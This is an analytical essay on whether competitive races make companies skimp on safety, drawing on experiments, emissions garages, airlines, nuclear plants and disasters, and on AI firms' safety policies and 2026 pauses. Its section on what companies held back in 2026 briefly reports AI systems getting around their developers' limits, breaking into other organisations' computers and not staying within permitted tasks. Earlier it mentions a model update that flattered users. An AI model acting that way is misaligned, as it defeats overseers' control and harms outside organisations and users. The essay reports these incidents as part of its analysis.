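*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company racing another for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.

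Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. In each round, two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. When only one player chose unsafely, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken the most steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

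A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk for a player who had made only unsafe moves was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and it was half that for a player who had made unsafe moves half the time. The table shows what two players could expect from a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, and how often people chose the unsafe move from the second round on.

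| Maximum risk | Each player's expected earnings if both are always safe | If both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two players do slightly better if both are reckless than if both play safe. At 60% and 90% they do far worse, yet people still chose the unsafe move more than half the time. Much of the temptation comes from the prize, because a single unsafe move is enough to win all 100 units against an opponent who always plays safe. Even in the 90% group, making one unsafe move out of nine carries only a 10% risk, and it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

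Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both were wrong. They expected fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how they would play, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, did make unsafe choices more often. But 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe choices was no longer clear after they adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

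The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses, covering 338 people and 2,888 decisions. The best predictor of an unsafe move was that the opponent had just made one. The coefficient was 0.607, which means the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one. Someone who would play unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe one. This applies to a player who had just played safe and was roughly level in the race. In the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient fell to 0.282, and chance could just about explain it.

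The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. That result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those in front were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are only associations, since every move depends on the whole history of the game.

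Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether having one made people reckless. It lacked a comparison group playing alone for a guaranteed 100 units. With a maximum risk of 60%, each unsafe move in a nine-round game would lose a lone player about 7 units on average and gain them only about 1, so nobody who understood the rules would have a financial reason to make one. If people playing alone still chose the unsafe move 30% of the time, out of boredom or because they enjoy a gamble, the race would explain only about half of the 56%, but it would explain nearly all of it if they did so 5% of the time.

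Each player in the experiment also bore the full loss from a setback. The company with six weeks of tests left would pay for only part of the harm from an accident, so it would have less reason to be careful than the players did.

### Experiments with and without a rival

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, did include people who had no rival. They invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and ran 45 of the designs, each with a competing group and a control group. They randomly assigned 18,123 participants to an experiment and to one of its two groups.

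In one design, people earned 10p for every puzzle they claimed to have solved, and those in the competing group got another 70p if they claimed more than a randomly chosen rival. The measure of immorality was how much people exaggerated. In another design, the competing group did a dull task for a £10 prize that went only to the best of 25. Everyone then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

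On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the competitor would have behaved worse about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Results varied between designs by more than chance would explain. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Huber and colleagues estimated, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect on average.

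If the race models are right, competition should do the most damage where bad behaviour helps people win. Bad behaviour did help in 26 of the 45 designs, as when people exaggerated their puzzle scores, but Huber and colleagues found no good evidence that competition had a larger effect in those designs. That counts a little against the race models, although the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

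None of the designs measured safety, and the stakes were mostly pence. The result makes it unlikely that having a competitor turns ordinary people into cheats, but it is much weaker evidence about how managers act when they expect to lose $300 million by waiting.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and sets a fixed price for the test. A car that fails needs repairs, so many owners would prefer a lenient garage, even though other people breathe the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points, and by slightly more after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, model and location. Only 7% of cars fail, so with each extra nearby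 garage, about 1 in 100 cars that should have failed passes instead.

Other evidence points to cheating rather than to cleaner cars or better mechanics in busy areas. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect was also 0.25 percentage points per neighbour for cars built before 2001, but close to zero for newer ones. The rules for older cars are looser, so mechanics can more easily make a faulty one pass by wiping the error codes from its computer.

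Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to neighbouring garages as established ones did. They had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting prices, because the state had fixed the price. Failing a car was expensive for any garage, because the car's owner was 11% less likely to return the following year.

The conditions here are almost ideal for competition to damage safety, because the customer gains from a weak test and other people bear the harm. The same could happen in AI if developers choose among competing auditors. The White House accord doesn't name a common auditor for them to use. An auditor that insisted on the last six weeks of tests might lose the contract to one that accepted two weeks.

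But having no close rivals did not make garages honest. Of the garages that never had a competitor within 0.2 miles, 9.6% were in the most lenient tenth in the state, compared with 10.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of these isolated garages presumably had a competitor half a mile away. Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier studies, mostly of an older and more easily manipulated test, estimating that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. If fraud is anywhere near as common in the newer test, one more competitor adds only a little to it.

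### Airlines and the companies that build their planes

Aviation is the standard example of an industry that stayed safe under competition. The American government controlled airlines' fares and routes until 1978, when it let them compete. Many people feared that airlines would skimp on maintenance. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found no increase in the risk of accidents after deregulation. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, counts an average of 6.3 fatal accidents a year before deregulation and 3.8 after. Better aircraft and air traffic control had been making flying safer for decades, so the fall should not be credited to competition, but there is no sign that competition made flying less safe.

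The government had stopped setting prices but kept its safety rules and inspectors. An airline also cannot hide that one of its planes has crashed. Rose notes that passengers, employees and insurers all have strong reasons to watch an airline's safety and penalise it for spending too little, and pilots have the strongest reason because they are on board.

Airlines' profits mattered more for safety than the change in the law. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation in Rose's data, its accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with itself in other years, so it isn't just a result of some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety. It was strongest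 among the smaller airlines, and she found no clear link among the largest.

Competition could therefore reduce safety by reducing profits. But an airline can also lose money because fuel is expensive or people are travelling less, and a monopoly with a tight budget may be tempted to spend less on safety too.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Airlines close to their goal were the most likely to have an accident, perhaps because a small saving could determine whether they met it.

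This conflicts somewhat with Rose's finding that lower profits mean more accidents, though she looked at the level of profit and the later study looked at the distance from a target. If the later result is right, an AI company without a close rival might similarly rush out a model before the end of the quarter to satisfy its investors.

In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives listed pressure to compete with Airbus first among its explanations for the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Airbus was selling a new, fuel-efficient plane, and Boeing wanted to match it quickly and cheaply. Boeing added software to the MAX that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and most pilots did not know the software existed. Boeing had also promised one airline a discount of $1 million a plane if pilots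 needed simulator training to fly the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to keep that training out of the requirements.

Boeing, like the airlines, would face ruinous publicity after a crash, and it still took the risk. One difference is that the aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of approving the plane to Boeing's own employees, so the outside check that had protected passengers when airlines began to compete was weaker. Boeing is probably the closest industrial parallel to the company whose rival is about to release a product, but it is one case, and the committee looked for causes after the fact.

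### Nuclear plants that began to compete

Around 2000, several American states let utilities sell their nuclear reactors to companies that would sell the electricity at market prices. About half of the country's reactors were sold. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared the change in safety at plants that were sold with the change over the same years at plants that were not. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced all plants alike, such as new federal rules.

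Hausman's measures included fires, unplanned events that could lead to an accident, and workers' exposure to radiation. She found no evidence that safety got worse after the sales and some evidence that it improved, even though the plants were producing more electricity.

The most likely reason is that a nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut. At a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is off. A regulated utility could often recover much of that loss from its customers, but the new owners could not. Many faults that endanger the public also stop the plant, so an owner that prevents breakdowns to protect its profits also prevents some accidents. The federal regulator also kept inspectors at every site. And the owners weren't in a race, because a company can't win the electricity market by starting a few weeks before its competitors.

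Hausman's results cover fairly minor events, because no American reactor melted down in those years, so they may not apply to precautions that reduce output and guard against very rare accidents. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delayed such a precaution. In 2001 the regulator wanted certain reactors inspected for cracks by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until it next shut down to refuel, and the regulator let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure.

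The regulator's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision to wait. The delay was nearly seven weeks, about as long as the tests in the example. The cost of shutting down early was enough to cause it, even though FirstEnergy had no rival about to overtake it.

### Disasters at organisations without close rivals

Most customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies much of northern California, cannot buy their gas or electricity delivery from anyone else. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. PG&E took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the explosion to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E had installed in 1956. The company's inspections had never found the fault. The board also blamed regulators for exempting old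 pipelines from pressure tests.

The pressure on PG&E came from the way regulators control a monopoly's prices. They decide in advance how much it may charge, based partly on what it expects to spend. If they allow $100 million a year for maintenance and the company spends $90 million, it can generally keep the other $10 million until the next review. An audit for California's utility regulator found that PG&E's gas transmission business earned about $430 million more than its authorised return between 1999 and 2010, while the company spent less on maintenance than regulators had allowed for.

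The San Bruno gas pipeline explosion made the public furious. PG&E tested and replaced many of its gas pipes, the state fined it $1.6 billion, and a federal jury convicted it of breaking pipeline safety laws. In November 2018, a worn hook holding up one of its power lines broke, and the live wire started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Investigators for the Butte County district attorney found that the hook had been in place for almost a century and that PG&E had reduced its inspections of such lines over the years. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

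Public anger at PG&E seems to have improved its gas business after the explosion, but it did much less for its electric business. The prospect of enormous damages didn't keep the hook from failing either. California's courts can make a utility pay for fires that its equipment starts even if it was not negligent, and PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 expecting to owe $30 billion or more. A loss that large should have justified almost any amount of inspection, so managers had probably either underestimated the risk or failed to look for it.

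NASA was the only American organisation launching people into space when the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had advised against launching below 12°C because cold could stop the rubber seals from working. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers did this to accommodate a major customer.

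The commission also described the strain of NASA's attempt to increase shuttle flights from nine in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990, which had left the agency short of spare parts and time to train crews. NASA had promised Congress cheap and frequent flights, so each delay made its budget harder to defend. There was also some competition. Europe's Ariane rocket was taking satellite customers from the shuttle, and NASA had been considering a second supplier for the boosters Thiokol made. Vaughan's explanation, that engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damaged seals, does not depend on this competition.

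The Soviet Union's nuclear industry had no commercial competitors when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, during a test of its safety equipment. International experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency at first mainly blamed the operators. In a revised report in 1992, they gave more weight to the reactor's design and to the neglect of safety throughout the Soviet system. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that the control rods, which were supposed to stop the nuclear reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers knew this but had not corrected the fault or made sure that operators understood it.

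At Chernobyl, demand for electricity created the kind of pressure that competition might create elsewhere. On the day before the explosion, the controller of the regional grid needed the reactor's power and delayed the test for about nine hours, so a night shift that had not prepared for the test had to run it. Secrecy probably did more damage. The authorities had not properly explained a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad, even to people who operated the same design. Soviet citizens did not know that anything had gone wrong, so they could hardly press for safer reactors, and there was no independent court or regulator to do it for them. Chernobyl is therefore evidence of what can happen without outside checks, and the lack of rivals may have had little to do with the accident.

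### The disasters that did not happen

These organisations are well known because they failed. A pipeline that runs safely does not prompt a public inquiry, so a list of disasters at monopolies cannot show that monopolies are more dangerous than competing firms, or even that they are often careless. Investigators also tend to find pressure when they look for it. NASA had a crowded timetable on many of the 24 shuttle flights that returned safely before *Challenger*, and a commission investigating any one of them could have found overworked staff and missing parts.

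The cases still show that companies can cut corners without a race or a war. PG&E neglected its pipes, and FirstEnergy didn't shut down its reactor on time. The pressures on them were the cost of maintenance and of a few weeks' lost output, which almost every business faces. A handful of examples is enough to show this, but estimating how much difference rivals make requires comparisons such as Hausman's or Bennett and colleagues', which include the uneventful years and the honest garages.

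Some organisations without rivals have very good safety records. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. The last, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people on board. The Navy then created the SUBSAFE programme, which requires proof that the parts keeping water out of a submarine meet strict standards. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been through the full programme.

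After NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, the investigation board cited the Navy's SUBSAFE program as an example of what the agency lacked. NASA's safety staff got their money and authority from the same managers who had to keep the shuttle on schedule. In the Navy, the people who certify a submarine are not responsible for its delivery date, and they can keep it in port until the paperwork is complete. An AI company that copied this arrangement would have someone with no responsibility for the launch decide about the last six weeks of testing.

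## What AI companies have done when rivals were close

OpenAI's safety staff lack the power that the Navy gives the people who certify its submarines. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a powerful model's safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the company's leaders decide. Those leaders also watch their rivals, and in April 2025 they added a provision about rivals to the company's safety rules.

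### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

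The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a rival's model without safeguards creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe within a year, and each further model with weakened safeguards adds half a percentage point. OpenAI could call half a point too small to matter, but if four companies each reasoned this way, the risk would reach 7%. The promise of a public announcement is more useful, because outsiders would at least know that the company had used the exception.

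Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported mixed reactions from experts. Some praised OpenAI for publishing the framework at all and defining risks more clearly. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, wrote that competitive pressure really governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

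But OpenAI relaxed other rules in the same update without mentioning rivals. It stopped testing models before release for their ability to manipulate people, and said it would address that danger through its terms of use and monitoring for misuse. It would also consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, where it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular use. A company without competitors could have made all of these changes to save money, or because it thought the old rules were poor. One safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that manipulation is hard to test for before release.

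### Testing that shrank from months to days

A few days before the new framework appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called this "reckless".

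When a journalist asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the new framework. In it, OpenAI argues that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs faster tests. It had built automated tests to keep up and said that experts would continue to examine models in depth.

This could be a good reason. If a new model differs only slightly from one that testers have examined for months, a few days may be enough to check the differences. Automated tests can also run thousands of questions overnight. But they mostly cover questions that somebody has already thought of, and people need time to find new kinds of faults. Ten days after the framework, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had no test for that fault, though some of its expert testers had felt uneasy. More time would have helped only if somebody had used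 it to follow up on their doubts.

To tell whether OpenAI cut a corner, an outsider would need to know what testers used to find in the later weeks. If they had found almost nothing after the first week with several earlier models, more testing was already unlikely to uncover a serious fault. If they had kept finding serious faults into the third month, testing for only a few days would be reckless, however good the automated tests were.

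### Anthropic's promise to wait while ahead

Anthropic went further than OpenAI in tying its rules to its rivals' actions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced that commitment with three that depend on what competitors do.

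The best-known commitment applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The policy's working test for such a model is roughly whether it could compress two years of AI progress into one. In that case, Anthropic will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

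None of the three promises a delay when a careless rival is close behind. The race models predict the most danger in this situation, which may also be the most common one. Leading AI models now typically stay in front for only about seven weeks, which is hardly a significant lead. Anthropic's commitment for when all competitors are careful is also fragile, because one competitor whose carefulness is in doubt is enough to release the company from it. If five competitors each have an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of their safeguards, the chance that all five do so is only 33%.

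Anthropic's main reason for weakening its promise is the collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the rest. It said this situation had not yet arisen, which means it weakened its promise in anticipation of a race that would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

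Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the policy. Its models had passed most of the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous in practice. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but stronger models were available by the time they ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Some of the safeguards the old policy implied might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies.

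That last reason would apply even to a company with no rivals, because a promise to pause until it has built something it can't build is a promise to stop for good. The race explains why Anthropic made its promises depend on competitors, but it probably doesn't explain the whole retreat.

Tegmark was not persuaded. He argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies had themselves to blame for the race, because for years they had resisted binding rules when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. Anthropic can reply that its policy helped bring about laws. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. It also says its staff built better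 filters against weapons advice because the old policy barred them from launching without them. If so, making the promise binding did some good, which is a reason to regret that it no longer is.

The new policy sets a minimum. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, and it paused that autumn.

### What companies held back in 2026

In 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic got around the limits their developers had set, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models, and it stopped work on its most capable models again in September. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that the September stop lasted 11 days.

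| Company | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training aimed at preparing its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | An incident, and signs of dangerous hacking ability |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | An incident |
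| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still held back in mid-November | Tests in which it did not reliably stay within its permitted tasks |
| Anthropic | Training exercises it considered higher-risk | Several weeks in summer | Incidents |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who cited safety and security.

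The delays did not stop companies from releasing powerful models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with extra safeguards. The company's 2025 framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, so the August pause is some evidence that a company can follow a written rule when rivals are close. However, OpenAI also started rewriting the framework that month, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Outsiders will have to compare the two versions to see whether the rules became stricter or looser.

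OpenAI had good reasons to stop apart from public opinion. A company that has just lost control of a model may lose control of it again, which raises p, and a second incident would bring investigators and angry customers, which raises L, the company's loss from an accident. It stopped in September even though delay was expensive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's pause. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

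Permanent safeguards can slow a company more than a pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs. If that applied to everything OpenAI runs, the same chips would do about a sixth less useful work, equivalent to losing two months a year. The increase probably applies to only part of the work, but even a fifth of that loss would equal a 12-day pause every year.

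### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is the closest real parallel to the six weeks of tests in the example, though it came before training rather than release. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as explaining that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, which means making the model reliably do what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

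Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this. One commenter on the post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pre-training and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer who is generally scornful of the essay, notes that Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October, in the documents for its stock market listing, a delay of "more than a month". A false statement there could bring lawsuits, so he believes that Anthropic did delay something.

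He also noticed that Anthropic did not delay the products that would earn money that quarter. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, while holding back some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved.

This matters for distinguishing a race from ordinary business pressure. A company that cared only about staying ahead would protect the training of its next model and might let a current product slip, while one that cared mainly about this quarter's revenue would protect the product and might delay the training. Anthropic's choices in November look more like the second. But the next model's training may simply have been the right thing to delay, because that model will be more dangerous and more tempting to steal. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay appeared, but index funds had to buy the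 stock that day anyway.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had delayed a product for longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. If his account is right, Anthropic used a long lead for safety, as the theory predicts.

### What insiders say they would do together

Many people in the industry say they would slow down if everyone else did. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to back an international system that could slow AI development. The signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording,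 so the letter isn't purely a staff protest against employers.

In a September essay, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the evaluator access without waiting for other companies. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," in a post quoted by Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and supported giving evaluators access. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and cited Meta's own delay as an example of a company acting alone.

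By the end of November both companies had made more detailed proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He still thought a complete stop was neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards are needed so that cautious companies don't end up "at a competitive disadvantage".

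One of Amodei's proposals roughly shows how much he thinks competition matters. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build stronger ones. He wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. So he would accept a delay four to six times as long if his rivals had to accept it too.

All of these statements come from people with a stake in the answer. A company can comfortably say it would be careful if its rivals were, because this admits the danger but blames the rivals. A shared limit on the pace of development also suits a leading company, since it makes overtaking harder, while a company trying to catch up has a reason to oppose one. The positions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta fit that pattern, although each may sincerely believe what it says. Their statements are better evidence when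 they come with a commitment that burdens the company, such as having an outside evaluator work on its premises.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with some rough odds. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result is 70%. Now add an invented cost, and say that a delay reduces its chance of being first to 40%. The overall chance is then

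0.4 × s + 0.6 × 0.6

where s is the chance that AI goes well if Anthropic still wins. The delay helps only if s rises above 85%. An improvement to 83% would make the world slightly less safe if Anthropic waited alone, but slightly safer if its rivals waited as well and its chance of winning stayed at one half.

The weakness is that managers at every company can believe theirs is the safe one. If OpenAI's leaders used the same figures with the names swapped, both companies would refuse to wait, and at least one would be wrong about the benefit. The blogger thezvi raises a related objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei hopes for a race to the top, in which Anthropic's good practices attract recruits and customers and other companies copy them. This works well only if Anthropic stays near the front, which speeds up everyone else, and thezvi thinks even its best practices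 are far from good enough.

### Separating a race from ordinary business

If competition shortens testing, companies should test for longer when they are further ahead. GPT-4 fits this theory, since OpenAI tested it for six months and it then led for about a year. Mythos fits too, if Amodei's account is accurate. OpenAI's testing time reportedly fell to a few days in 2025, when leads were short, but by then OpenAI also had far more customers and its tests were more automated. If a new model will earn ten times as much per week, each week of testing costs ten times as much in lost sales, even for a monopolist. GPT-6.1 Astra fits the theory badly, because OpenAI held it back for weeks when rivals were close.

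A handful of famous models is too few to show whether companies test less when rivals are close. The lead has changed often enough since 2024 to allow a more careful comparison. It would record how long each developer tested each model and how far ahead the developer was at the time. It should follow the same company through good and bad periods, as Rose did with airlines, because some companies may be both better at building AI and more careful.

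The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 graded seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. The companies that were mostly behind them did worse. xAI and Meta each got a D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F. These grades are consistent with the race models, in which a team that has fallen behind has the strongest reason to gamble. They are also consistent with some companies caring more about safety, or with Chinese companies publishing less in the form that American graders look for. Meta's advertising profits could easily have paid for more safety work.

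xAI offers a small test of what happens when a follower catches up. Its Grok 4 topped at least one independent ranking when it came out in July 2025. Being in front did not make the company noticeably more careful, since it released the model without a safety report and published one only in August. xAI knew, of course, that its lead might last only weeks.

Anthropic has also made changes to its policy that a race doesn't obviously explain. In October 2024 it doubled the interval between its main rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its security standard to its models, it narrowed the list of thieves the standard had to stop, leaving out sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger at that level did not justify the extra protection. Both explanations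 are plausible, and it is also plausible that, even without a rival, a company finds it easier to change a rule than to miss a deadline.

The best evidence would come from a period when rivals had slowed down too. If race pressure was the main problem, companies should keep their promises and take the extra time. If they still shortened their tests, the pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as investors. Autumn 2026 was fairly close to such a period, because OpenAI was withholding a model while Anthropic delayed its training. But neither could be sure how long the other would wait, and Google and the Chinese developers had not agreed to do the same.

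The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could make such a comparison possible, and the White House accord encourages similar arrangements at other companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could see the original date for a training run, the tests the policy called for, and the reasons managers gave for changing either. If Anthropic starts pre-training in January before the security work is finished, an evaluator could find out whether managers went ahead because they were worried about OpenAI or about the next quarterly results.

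## What war and national emergency do to safety measures

In a war, finishing the last six weeks of tests can be the wrong choice even from the public's point of view. Suppose the model could protect hospitals against an enemy's cyberattacks, which are killing five people a week. A six-week delay would lead to 30 deaths. If the tests have a 1 in 100 chance of uncovering a fault that would kill 1,000 people, they would save 10 lives on average, so releasing early is better. If the fault would kill 10,000 people, the tests would save 100 lives on average, and the company should finish them.

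The company would still be cutting a safety corner by releasing early, because the emergency has changed only how much harm a delay would do. Releasing early would be a reasoned risk if somebody had honestly weighed that harm against the danger of release, but neglect if nobody had, or if the company could have removed the danger without losing time.

### What war changes

War can weaken the power of customers, courts and voters to punish a careless company, all at the same time. A commercial race gives companies more to lose by delaying, but it leaves that power in place.

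| What war can change | Who loses influence over safety | What may still encourage care |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs lives or battles | Voters and staff who come to fear the enemy more than the product | Fear of a fault that would help the enemy |
| The state becomes the main customer | Private customers | Military testers, and a buyer that suffers from faults itself |
| The government waives liability | Victims, courts, and investors worried about lawsuits | Prosecution for fraud |
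| Secrecy hides tests and accidents | The press, voters, and staff who might speak out | Legislators and inspectors with access |
| The government compels supply | Managers who would rather wait | Judges, if they are willing to intervene |

American law allows some of this without a declaration of war. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and it protects the company from damages for what it does to comply. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some lawsuits over faulty designs. This protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives contractors a reason to report bad test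 results, which a blanket waiver would not.

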